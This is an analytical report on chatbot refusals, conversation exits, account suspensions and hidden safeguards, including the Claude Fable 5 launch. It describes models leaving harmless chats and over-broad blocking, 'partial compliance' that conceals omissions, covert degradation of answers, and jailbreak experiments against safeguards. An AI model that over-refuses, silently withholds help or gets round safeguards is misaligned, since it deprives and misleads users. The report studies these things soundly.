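Someone who takes model welfare seriously could object that the feature does too little. Claude has to sit through several rounds of abuse before it may leave, and the user can then open a new chat and start again. Ensign and colleagues warn that the last-resort rule may exclude cases that matter. They also list ways in which an exit could backfire:

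- Training a model to be helpful may suppress signs of distress, because leaving is unhelpful to the user.
- Users may learn to avoid triggering an exit without treating the model any better.
- Mentioning the exit in a model's instructions may lead it to expect abuse and to trust the user less.

### Giving models a way to leave

Ensign and colleagues also ran the most detailed experiments on when models leave conversations. Ensign was in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic and Fish works there, so the experiments are not an independent check on Anthropic's policy. But the team published its code and data, and the models it used are available to others.

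The researchers gave models three ways to leave a conversation. The first was a tool, as in Claude's case. The second was a fixed phrase that the model could write at any point. In the third, the researchers paused the conversation after each reply and asked the model whether it wanted to continue or switch to a new conversation. They then removed the question and the model's answer so neither affected what followed.

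The conversations came from two collections of real exchanges between people and OpenAI's models. WildChat has a million conversations, roughly 410,000 of them in English, and the researchers used a quarter of the English ones. ShareGPT has about 95,000. Three openly available models, from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families, responded to every user message in each conversation in turn. The researchers measured the share of conversations in which a model chose to leave at least once.

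That share ranged from 0.28% to 32%, depending on the model, the collection and the method of leaving. The researchers gave two reasons why these figures are probably too high.

The earlier replies in each conversation came from a different model. In a separate test, inserting another model's reply raised exit rates, in some cases to about four times their normal level. Part of the cause may be GPT-4's stock apology, since other models often left the conversation after it appeared. The researchers don't understand why.

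The inserted question also caused errors. If a user had been asking for translations, for example, the model might translate the question instead of answering it. The researchers examined 8,319 cases in which Qwen left WildChat conversations and found that 1,852 (22%) were errors of this kind. Allowing for both problems, they estimate real exit rates of 0.06% to 7%. The top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, so the study doesn't establish a typical exit rate for chatbots.

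Models left conversations when users were abusive or made dangerous requests, but also when they wrote in capital letters, described something disgusting or discussed writer's block. Qwen sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake. Its stated reason was that it no longer trusted itself to give accurate information.

To compare more models, the researchers wrote BailBench, a set of 1,630 single prompts based on these situations. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for openly available models. About 90% of the prompts concern harmful requests, a far higher share than in ordinary use.

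### Leaving without refusing

The situations in which a model leaves a conversation partly overlap with those in which it refuses. In up to 13% of the real conversations, depending on the model and method, a model left without having refused anything. Across many models, the refusal rate on BailBench did not appear to predict the exit rate, though the statistical tests were inconclusive.

In the test most relevant to security, the researchers placed known jailbreak prompts and a compliant reply before the BailBench questions for two small Qwen models. Refusals fell, as expected, but exits tended to rise. The estimated share of cases in which a model would answer but also choose to leave reached 34% with some jailbreaks, compared with 0% to 2% without them.

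This suggests that an exit option could stop some attempts that get past a model's training to refuse. But the models may have been reacting to the style of the jailbreak rather than the harmful question. Many jailbreaks involve role-play, and the researchers found that models sometimes leave harmless role-play too. If style is the cause, a model could also leave a conversation with a novelist who is writing a villain's dialogue.

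The 34% is also partly a calculation. A model that uses the tool or the fixed phrase may write nothing else, so the researchers couldn't observe whether it would have refused. They measured refusals separately, without an exit available, and multiplied the probabilities for each prompt:

*P*(leaves without refusing) ≈ *P*(does not refuse) × *P*(leaves)

If a model refuses a prompt half the time and leaves 20% of the time, the formula gives 10%. The true figure could be anywhere from zero, if the model leaves only when it would have refused, to 20%, if it leaves only when it would have complied. The formula is accurate only if leaving and refusing are unrelated for a given prompt.

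### Why a simulated exit differs from a real one

In the standard version of these experiments, the researchers told the models that choosing to leave would not affect the conversation. Qwen3-8B's reasoning often repeated this and included the phrase "just a check". When a deployed model ends a chat, it cuts off a person, so it might leave more or less often than models did in these experiments.

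The smaller Qwen2.5 model sometimes kept calling the exit tool, up to 15 times, when nothing happened. In one case it stopped after 13 attempts and wrote the story the user had asked for.

Small changes in the question also had large effects. On 59 neutral prompts, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, chose to leave 59% of the time when that option came first and 11% of the time when the option to continue came first. It was an extreme case, but other models also favoured one position. A rate that depends this much on the order of two options is weak evidence of how often a model would leave a real user.

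The instructions also differ, since the models in the study could leave whenever they preferred a new conversation, whereas Claude may leave only after repeatedly trying to redirect the conversation. Most of the BailBench experiments used one to three user messages and left out abusive users, so they barely cover the situation Anthropic built its feature for. Saved conversations also can't show what a real user would do next, such as calm down, edit a message or open a new chat. A company could answer these questions by publishing how many conversations its chatbot ends and what happens afterwards.

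### Suspending the account

A company can restrict an account even if the model would continue the conversation, but it must be able to identify the user. Microsoft required people to sign in to use the full version of Bing Chat, partly so that it could act on violations of its code of conduct.

Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms* let the company limit, suspend or end a person's use at any time, without notice and for any reason, subject to the law. Suspicion of fraud or illegal activity was enough. A suspended user could appeal through the service, but Microsoft reserved the right to make a suspension permanent. OpenAI also allows appeals. A right to appeal is of little use if the company doesn't explain what the user did wrong, because the user then has to guess what to contest.

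In 2023, Deng and colleagues noticed that repeated failed jailbreak attempts on Ernie, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, led to account suspension. They don't record how many attempts it took. They left Ernie out of their first round of tests partly because of the suspensions. The penalty therefore deterred them, although they were researchers who reported the flaws they found to the companies concerned.

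A more serious case became public in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT since the previous summer how to make poisons or build biological weapons. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report anyone to the authorities, and was not legally required to.

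Suspending users who had already received an answer could only prevent follow-up questions from the same account, though someone carrying out a long project would probably have some. The report doesn't cover how soon the suspensions came, whether any of the users returned under another name, or how many were students or novelists. The Decoder adds that executives reportedly warned staff against models that refused too often, because refusals would block health researchers. A company that loosens refusals for that reason relies more on catching misuse afterwards.

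### What each measure costs an attacker and an honest user

| Measure | Persistent attacker | User flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's turn limit | Has to rebuild the context every few turns | Has the same trouble, as does everyone else |
| Bing's closed chat | Starts a new topic without the earlier context | Loses the context, often without knowing why |
| Claude's ended conversation | Opens a new chat or edits an earlier message | Does the same, and keeps the earlier work |
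| Auren's block | Waits, for longer after repeated offences | Loses all conversations in the app for that time |
| Account suspension | Needs another account | Loses the account unless an appeal succeeds |

The difference between losing a chat and losing an account grows with the number of attempts. In Anthropic's paid tests, the jailbreaks that worked on every target question took an average of 27 hours to find. If a service interrupted an attacker every 20 minutes over that time, it would do so 81 times. Opening a new chat after each interruption, at ten seconds each, would take the attacker less than 14 minutes in total. If the service suspended the account each time instead, the attacker would need 81 replacement accounts from a company that may be trying to stop banned users from signing up again.

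Suspension is therefore a far stronger deterrent, but it can hurt an honest user more than an attacker. An attacker who expects to lose an account keeps nothing valuable in it, while an honest user may have years of conversations there and use it for work every day.

A company can reduce mistakes by waiting for several flags before it suspends anyone, but this does little for people who often discuss subjects that trigger false positives. Anthropic's classifiers blocked about 3.4% of the chemistry conversations in its 2025 test. At that rate, a chemistry student with 100 such conversations would have three or four blocked without doing anything wrong, while most other users would have none. If the company only counted flags, it would single out the student, so someone has to read the conversations.

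Some options, such as fallback, are milder than closing a chat or an account. Ensign and colleagues suggest time-outs that begin with one conversation and extend to the whole account only if the behaviour continues. They also propose letting the model stay silent without closing the chat, so that the conversation can resume if an angry user calms down or changes the subject. An honest user could then recover from a mistake by sending one more message, and the model would not have to answer further messages from an attacker.

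## Experiments on how people react to being refused

A mistaken refusal does less harm if the user is willing to try again. Some researchers have asked people to rate refusals, while others have studied real users' votes and chat logs.

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on styles of denial with about 105 participants. According to Li and colleagues' summary, participants found brief denials more frustrating than ones that gave information or pointed them elsewhere, and rated them less useful, appropriate and relevant.

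### Five answers to one question

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapted three styles from that experiment (direct refusal, explanation and redirection) and added partial compliance and full compliance. One of the test questions was "What's the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone?" The answers below are invented examples of the five strategies.

| Strategy | Invented answer |
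|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't help with recovering messages." |
| Refusal with explanation | "I can't help with this, because recovering messages from a phone could expose someone's private conversations." |
| Redirection | "I can't take you through recovering messages, but I can suggest some guides to backing up a phone." |
| Partial compliance | "It depends on the phone, the app and how much time has passed. Backups often play a part, and acting quickly tends to help." |
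| Full compliance | "Look in the app's recently deleted folder first. If the messages aren't there, find a backup from before you deleted them, save anything newer, and restore the phone from that backup." |

Zheng and colleagues count the first four as refusals, although the partial answer contains no explicit refusal. Someone who had lost their messages could read it and conclude that little more is known.

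The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person used four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. For each chatbot, the participant picked two topics from a list of five and received a ready-made question on each and a motive to imagine. In the phone example, the harmless motive was to help a relative who had accidentally deleted messages, and the harmful one was to expose someone else's private conversations.

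GPT-4o wrote all the answers in advance. One group of participants got full answers when their motive was harmless and refusals when it was harmful, and the other group got the reverse. Each participant saw four full answers and one example of each kind of refusal, and rated each answer immediately after reading it. The eight answers per person produced 3,840 sets of ratings.

### How people rated each strategy

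The ratings run from 1 to 7. A high number is good in every column except the last.

| Strategy | Helpful | Satisfying | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Would use again | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 4.28 | 3.41 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 3.24 | 4.57 |
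| Refusal with explanation | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 3.30 | 4.61 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 2.51 | 5.15 |

Full compliance did best on every measure, followed by partial compliance and then direct refusal. Compared with full compliance, satisfaction was 1.41 points lower for partial compliance and 3.45 points lower for direct refusal. Zheng and colleagues are referring to this difference when they say that partial compliance reduces negative perceptions by more than half.

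To compare the influence of the strategy with that of the user's motive, they used eta squared (η²), the share of the variation in ratings that goes with one factor:

η² = variation explained by the factor ÷ total variation

Suppose two people rate a direct refusal 2 and 4, and two others rate a full answer 5 and 7. The overall average is 4.5. The squared distances of the four ratings from that average add up to 13, which is the total variation. Replacing each rating with the average for its strategy gives 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the squared distances of these from 4.5 add up to 9. Eta squared is 9 ÷ 13, or about 0.69, so the strategy accounts for about 69% of the variation. The rest is disagreement between people who saw the same strategy.

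For judgments of whether an answer was ethically appropriate, eta squared was 0.219 for the strategy and 0.0004 for the motive. The strategy accounted for about a fifth of the variation and the motive for less than a thousandth. (Zheng and colleagues seem to have used a variant called partial eta squared, which leaves variation explained by other factors out of the total. In another of their analyses, the four values for helpfulness add up to 1.44, which the ordinary version can't do. Here the other factors are so small that the two versions nearly agree.)

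Whether an answer matched what the participant expected had an even larger effect, with an eta squared of 0.733 for satisfaction. This result is less informative than it looks because the same person rated both the match and their satisfaction, one shortly after the other, and getting the answer they expected is already close to being satisfied with it.

### Whether the motive really makes no difference

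The 0.0004 is an average over full answers and refusals, and a harmful motive affects them in opposite directions. Zheng and colleagues also published a more detailed analysis that separates the two motives. Adding up its coefficients gives these approximate ratings of ethical appropriateness:

| Strategy | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 5.5 | 5.2 |
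| Redirection | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Refusal with explanation | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Direct refusal | 3.1 | 4.1 |

People who imagined a harmful motive rated direct refusals as more appropriate, by about one point, than people who imagined a harmless one. They rated full answers as slightly less appropriate. People therefore seem to care whether a refusal is deserved, though less than they care about getting an answer. The motive appears not to matter overall because the two effects almost cancel out.

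Zheng and colleagues conclude from the same analysis that people with a harmful motive react more negatively to refusals. They base this on individual terms in their statistical model, which also included a term for whether the response suited the motive. In this experiment, the strategy and the motive together fully determine that term, so the model has no unique way to divide the effect among the terms, and only their totals are meaningful. The totals for satisfaction also contradict the conclusion, since a direct refusal scored 0.66 points higher with a harmful motive, and partial compliance scored about the same with either motive.

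The bigger limitation is how mild the questions were. They included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" Someone planning a misleading advertisement for a fad diet might ask the second question, but a full answer would hardly help them do harm. Participants might have judged full compliance very differently if the question had been about making a nerve agent. They were also only pretending to have a motive, and the researchers could not check whether they kept it in mind.

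### What real users vote for

People on the website Chatbot Arena type their own prompts, so they don't have to pretend. They read answers from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. He kept only conversations with a single prompt, so that each vote was about one pair of answers.

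Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier that sorted the rest. The classifier matched his labels on 88% of the answers he had set aside for testing. In an "ethical" refusal, the chatbot cites safety, law or morality, or declines a request that raises such concerns. In a "technical" one, it cites a limitation, such as having no access to current prices. In an answer with a disclaimer, it mentions one of these concerns but still attempts the task.

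| Kind of answer | Won, against any answer | Won, against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Ties were common, and normal answers won 36% of the time, slightly more often than they lost. Ethical refusals lost 51% of the time, and won only 4% of votes when compared with normal answers.

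Ethical refusals also did worse than technical ones, which fits Li and colleagues' concern about moralising, but the two kinds of refusal respond to different requests. A person can see why a model without internet access can't give today's gold price, but may see no good reason for it to refuse to tell a rude joke. The votes therefore don't show how much of the difference is due to the moral tone and how much to the request.

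Of the ethical refusals, 70% were replies to prompts that OpenAI's moderation endpoint did not flag. Pasch's examples include jokes and cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 7% of votes on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones, so people were somewhat more accepting when the request was more clearly harmful. The figures for individual subjects are less reliable. The highest, 17% for hate speech, comes from only 41 refusals.

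Pasch acknowledges that people who visit a site for comparing models are not typical users. They also see both models' answers, so when one refuses and the other complies, the voter knows immediately that an answer was possible. Most people who get a refusal never see what another model would have written.

### Who stays after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied people who saw just one answer. He used public logs of conversations with 15 models to estimate how a refusal changes the chance that the user sends another message.

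People who make risky requests are less likely to continue the conversation whatever the model does, so comparing refused users with everyone else is misleading. With Koala, a small open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. When Kireyev adjusted for what users had asked, the difference fell to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Kireyev's solution uses the randomness in how models generate text. Ten conversations in the logs begin with the same request for a story about characters from the film *Encanto*. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once. Which conversation got the story was largely random, much like random assignment in an experiment. Kireyev compared conversations with nearly identical prompts in this way, and used a statistical model to adjust for differences in content and riskiness across the rest.

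He analysed each model separately on each collection of conversations, and 13 of these combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. In the other six, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. The reduction was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, at 17.4 points. It was 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version.

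The effect of a refusal depends on the users as well as the model. After a refusal from GPT-4o, users were 7.6 percentage points less likely to write again in a general sample of conversations, but only 2.9 points less likely in a sample weighted towards risky prompts. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, users in the risky sample were, if anything, more likely to write again after a refusal. The estimated increase was 8.2 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 5.9 to a rise of 22.2.

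Kireyev traced this increase to persistent users. Leaving aside empty messages, 78% of the messages that followed a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. Jailbreak tactics appeared in 17.3% of them, compared with 4.6% of the messages that followed a compliant answer.

A user who sends another message after a refusal might therefore be doing so because the conversation is useful or because they want to get around the refusal. Leaving is ambiguous too, since refusals are meant to make some users give up, such as someone planning a poisoning. Kireyev treats the loss of users as a drawback to weigh against the benefits of refusing, and warns companies not to apply his numbers to their own customers. Both sets of logs come from free research sites that attract enthusiasts and testers.

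### When an explanation helps

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, giving a reason for the refusal raised the rating for transparency from 2.72 to 4.25 and satisfaction from 2.07 to 2.84. Helpfulness rose less, from 1.70 to 2.30, presumably because the user knows why the chatbot won't help but still has to recover the messages.

Evidence from real use is consistent with this but less direct. Pasch found that ethical refusals won about 9 percentage points more often for each standard deviation of extra length, a large gain given an average win rate of 8%. Kireyev estimates that short refusals by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo reduced the chance of the user sending another message by 16.6 percentage points, and long ones by 9.6. Longer refusals often give a reason, but they can also suggest an alternative or just use more words, and neither researcher separated the effects of these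 differences.

All three results concern a single refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to several. They showed 599 participants 18 questions each, with a mix of correct answers, false answers and refusals, and asked them to rate their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. Bare refusals stated only that the system was unable to answer, while explained refusals added that it had found too little relevant information or conflicting information.

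| Condition | Refusals | Correct answers | False answers | Satisfaction with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 0 | 9 | 9 | – |
| Rare, unexplained | 2 | 8 | 8 | 1.23 |
| Rare, explained | 2 | 8 | 8 | 1.91 |
| Frequent, unexplained | 4 | 7 | 7 | 1.24 |
| Frequent, explained | 4 | 7 | 7 | 1.41 |

An explanation raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when refusals were rare, but by only 0.18 when they were frequent, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Even the best result, 1.91, is well below the middle of the scale. Across all 18 replies, people who saw rare, explained refusals were slightly less satisfied (3.21) than people who saw none (3.38).

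These refusals were about a lack of knowledge, not safety, which limits what they show about jailbreaks and false positives. "I found conflicting information" describes a problem with the evidence, while "This could help someone hurt people" describes a problem with the request, which the user may take personally. The experiment can't show whether safety explanations would work better, because they give a reason the user can respect, or worse, because they sound like an accusation.

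Repetition may also partly explain the result. The experiment used only two explanations, so participants in the frequent condition saw each one twice. Giving four specific reasons might have worked better than repeating two stock phrases.

If the pattern does carry over to safety refusals, explanations would help least where mistaken refusals are most common. They would do less for a chemistry student whose questions keep setting off a safeguard than for somebody who is refused once a year. This is an inference from an experiment on a different kind of refusal, but it suggests that better explanations are no substitute for fewer false positives.

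Nahar and colleagues also found that people preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. Refusals did not make people trust the remaining answers more. On average, participants gave the system about the same overall evaluation whether it refused or not, but people with a strong need for definite answers rated the systems that refused 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale.

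So if a company measured satisfaction with each reply, it would conclude that its chatbot should refuse less and guess more. It might not notice the refusals at all if it only asked customers what they thought of the product.

### The argument over partial compliance

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a way to keep users both safe and satisfied. The ratings support the claim about satisfaction. Partial compliance also has an advantage when the chatbot can't tell what the user wants, because the chatbot doesn't have to accuse anyone. It can give some information to a person helping a relative without giving instructions to a person spying on a partner.

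Training may discourage partial compliance, though. Zheng and colleagues tested six systems that score answers, including five reward models of the kind developers use in training. These systems often ranked partial compliance below every other kind of refusal, which the researchers think partly explains why models seldom use it. OpenAI's training since GPT-5 instead encourages it by rewarding safe answers for being helpful.

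The version people liked depends on not telling them that details are missing. Zheng and colleagues themselves call it "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and write that it creates an "illusion of compliance". Participants still rated it more transparent than a refusal that openly gave its reason, by 4.41 to 4.25. They may have been rating how forthcoming the answer seemed, since people can't mark an answer down for hiding a detail they don't know is missing.

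Participants did notice the difference between partial and full compliance to some extent. When asked how far the chatbot had complied, they scored partial compliance 1.34 points below full compliance, and direct refusals 4.18 points below. But each participant also saw four full answers to other questions, a comparison that someone who asks a chatbot one question about an unfamiliar subject doesn't have.

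This matters most when the safeguard is wrong. After a direct refusal, the person with the deleted messages at least knows to try a search engine or a repair shop. After the vague answer, they may give up, and the messages may be gone by the time they learn that a backup would have worked. Dai and colleagues similarly criticized models that quietly left out parts of a Wikipedia page. Users can't appeal an omission they haven't noticed, even if they are entitled to appeal.

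A general answer also carries a risk, because it might give a determined user the right technical terms, confirm that an approach is feasible, or outline a series of narrower questions. Zheng and colleagues did not test this. Their participants couldn't ask follow-up questions, and the researchers had screened every answer for harmful content. In OpenAI's tests, Yuan and colleagues found that the unsafe answers of models trained this way tended to do less harm, which is somewhat reassuring. But the tests graded answers individually, so they did not measure what someone could assemble from many answers.

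Hiding the omission probably does little to stop an attacker who has already studied the subject, because they will notice that the crucial step is missing and ask for it. An honest beginner is the most likely to be fooled. If so, the concealment does some harm to honest users and adds very little security.

A chatbot could give the same general information and add that it has left out the operational detail, roughly as GPT-5 did with the pyrotechnics question. It is unclear whether people would like this as much as the silent version. Redirection, the closest strategy in the experiment, scored 1.33 points lower for satisfaction. But in redirection the chatbot says that it is declining, and it tends to offer information on a safer topic instead of general information on the one the user asked about. Either of these differences from partial compliance could explain the lower score.

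Pasch, by contrast, found that an ethical disclaimer lowered the share of votes won by about 7 percentage points, compared with 37 for an ethical refusal, after adjusting for the models involved and the length of the answers. Voters evidently don't mind a warning much when useful content comes with it. But the answers with disclaimers attempted the task, so they may have contained details that a partial answer would leave out.

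A fairly simple experiment could settle whether disclosing a refusal changes how people rate it, by showing them the same partial answer with and without one sentence of disclosure. Until someone runs it, the ratings are good evidence for including useful information in a refusal but weak evidence for hiding that it is a refusal. They are not evidence about security, since the same participants liked full compliance best even when imagining a harmful motive.

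### Blocks, switches and ended chats

These experiments and logs deal with complete replies. None of the researchers measured how people react to an interrupted answer, a retraction, a notice that another model has taken over, or a closed conversation, so the claims below about those responses are inferences.

Users probably dislike seeing an answer replaced by a short notice at least as much as a direct refusal, the least popular strategy, because the notice resembles one and they also lose text they could see a moment earlier. Reactions to an interrupted answer are harder to predict. Someone who has already read the useful half may not care much, while someone who was about to reach the conclusion may be more annoyed than if the chatbot had refused at the start.

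Users would probably prefer fallback to a second model over any refusal, because they still get an answer. But people in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, so high satisfaction with fallback would not show that the second model's answers were good. The persistent users in Kireyev's logs suggest that some people would continue in a new chat after a chatbot ended the conversation.

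Companies could study how users react to interrupted answers without running an experiment. Kireyev notes that his method works for any feature of a reply that varies by chance when the prompt stays the same. Because a model's wording varies, a classifier that checks the answer may interrupt one reply and allow another to the same prompt. The company could then compare what the two users did next. The method would work much less well for a filter that checks only the prompt, because identical prompts would normally get the same result. Kireyev had a similar difficulty with one of Meta's Llama 2 models, which refused 68% of risky prompts. It refused many of them so predictably that there were too few comparable conversations in which it had answered.

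## Reports of wrongly blocked, withdrawn and altered answers

People who use chatbots for work or study usually report mistakes by posting a screenshot. The largest such dispute in 2026 was over Claude Fable 5, and almost everyone who complained had made an ordinary request. Researchers at Amazon produced the only jailbreak that changed the course of events.

### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Until then it had kept models of this class from the general public because they were so good at finding weaknesses in software. Fable came with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. A request that triggered a classifier went to Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. On average, they triggered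 in less than 5% of sessions.

An average like this can hide large differences between users. If 30 of every 1,000 sessions were about biology and the classifiers interrupted all of them, along with 15 of the other 970, the overall rate would be 4.5%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure. A programmer would see a switch in about one session in 65, and a biology student would see one in every session about biology.

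The real distribution may have been almost that lopsided. Silicon Canals reports that within a day of the launch, people were complaining that the classifiers sent routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, prions and cancer to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) confirms that the company intentionally launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. The question about mitochondria probably set off the filter because Anthropic had chosen to block so much of biology, not because the software misread it.

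These users lost the stronger model's answer but could still get one from Opus 4.8. That hardly matters for school biology, but it does for a cancer researcher who had picked Fable because the problem was hard. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before. Karpathy praised the model but found its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

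### A safeguard that users could not see

A fourth safeguard, aimed at people using Fable to develop rival frontier models, caused more anger. Fable would still answer their requests, but Anthropic's system would make the answers worse without telling them. Anthropic described this in the 319-page system card but left it out of the launch post. It has since rewritten the system card passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original.

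The original passage gave three examples of how this could work:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights and leaving the rest alone.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

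News reports disagree about what Anthropic had hidden. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, for instance, describes Fable as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. The original system card contradicts this, stating that Fable would not fall back to another model in these cases and that the interventions for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation were visible. In the launch post, Anthropic also promised to notify users of those three interventions. The hidden safeguard therefore covered only the development of rival models, and it altered Fable's own answers instead of rerouting requests.

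For the user, this differs from partial compliance, in which the model leaves out some detail. Suppose an engineer asks Fable how to spread the training of a large model over thousands of chips and gets a plausible design that runs badly. The engineer might spend weeks looking for their own mistake. They would get no notice or explanation and have no block to appeal, and nothing would prompt them to try another tool.

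Goldman collected the reactions. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and wrote that it strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would be less equally distributed.

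Anthropic's constitution, which describes Claude's intended character, commits Claude to helping as well as it can or making clear where it falls short. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the hidden safeguard plausibly broke this commitment at the level of the system around the model. On this view, a company's promises about how it trains a model are worth little if it can secretly change the model's behaviour afterwards.

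Anthropic changed the policy the next day and apologised. Willison (2026) reproduces its explanation to developers in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in cybersecurity and biology, and the API would return a reason. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time, whereas it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. The company now called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

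The case for hiding a safeguard has some merit. A visible block shows an attacker that a particular wording failed, and the developer may have to make the filter much broader to compensate. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentator on the forum LessWrong accepts this but argues that secrecy does more harm. If 0.03% of queries set off the hidden safeguard, that is 300 in every million. A visible filter ten times as broad would catch 3,000. But if people come to doubt the answers to 3% of queries, the hidden safeguard has undermined 30,000 answers, nearly all of which it never altered. The 3% is the commentator's illustration, and nobody has measured it. The argument is still good, because a hidden safeguard affects everyone who has reason to suspect it.

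Anthropic told Goldman that making the safeguard visible might lead to more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, describes the new fallback. It also reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in Mythos 5. Anthropic says the launched version did not increase the signs of distress. The reasoning failures are the more practical concern for users because they suggest that deliberately weakening a model can disrupt it in ways its developer did not plan.

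None of these accounts identifies a particular answer that the hidden safeguard made worse, and the critics were reacting to a document. According to the LessWrong commentary, many people on Twitter were confident that the true rate was far above 0.03%, but they had no way to check, because a deliberately weakened answer looks much like an ordinary bad one.

Anthropic now tells users of Opus 5 and 5.5 that every fallback to another model comes with a notice. That promise does not cover the safeguard that caused the trouble in June, which did not switch models.

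### The stricter filter in July

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the controls to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

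Anthropic played down the finding. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and it described the work as routine defence. It still trained a stricter classifier, which was in place when Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase.

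If Anthropic's account is right, closing a gap that gave attackers nothing new made things worse for programmers with no interest in jailbreaks. The programmers could at least see what had happened, because flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 with a notice.

Most complaints after the return, though, were about biology. NDTV Profit (2026) collected posts from people whose questions Fable had flagged. One had asked how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, another about mitochondria, and a third for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. According to the notice, the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe work. That explanation doesn't help users work out which part of a question to change.

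NDTV Profit describes these as refusals, but in the mitochondria case the user got a basic answer along with the notice, so at least some were probably fallbacks.

Some users claimed that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Fable in exchange for its return. Blocked questions about caterpillars are poor evidence for this, because Fable had blocked similar questions in June, before the government stepped in, and the change Anthropic announced on 30 June was to the cybersecurity classifier. One of the angriest posts called the model "as useless as before", and its handling of biology questions probably had not changed.

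### Why Anthropic chose a broad filter

Anthropic calls the extra breadth a safety margin. It designed the classifier to block even requests that are probably harmless, so that only clearly safe ones get through. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary then reaches material in the margin, which is unlikely to help anyone do harm. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model and expected users to find it frustrating.

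By the launch, people in a paid search for flaws had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the British government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. An outside partner sent Fable single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. But a filter that blocked every question about computers would also pass that test. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, which withstood many attackers in 2024 and 2025, also blocked 44% of ordinary traffic.

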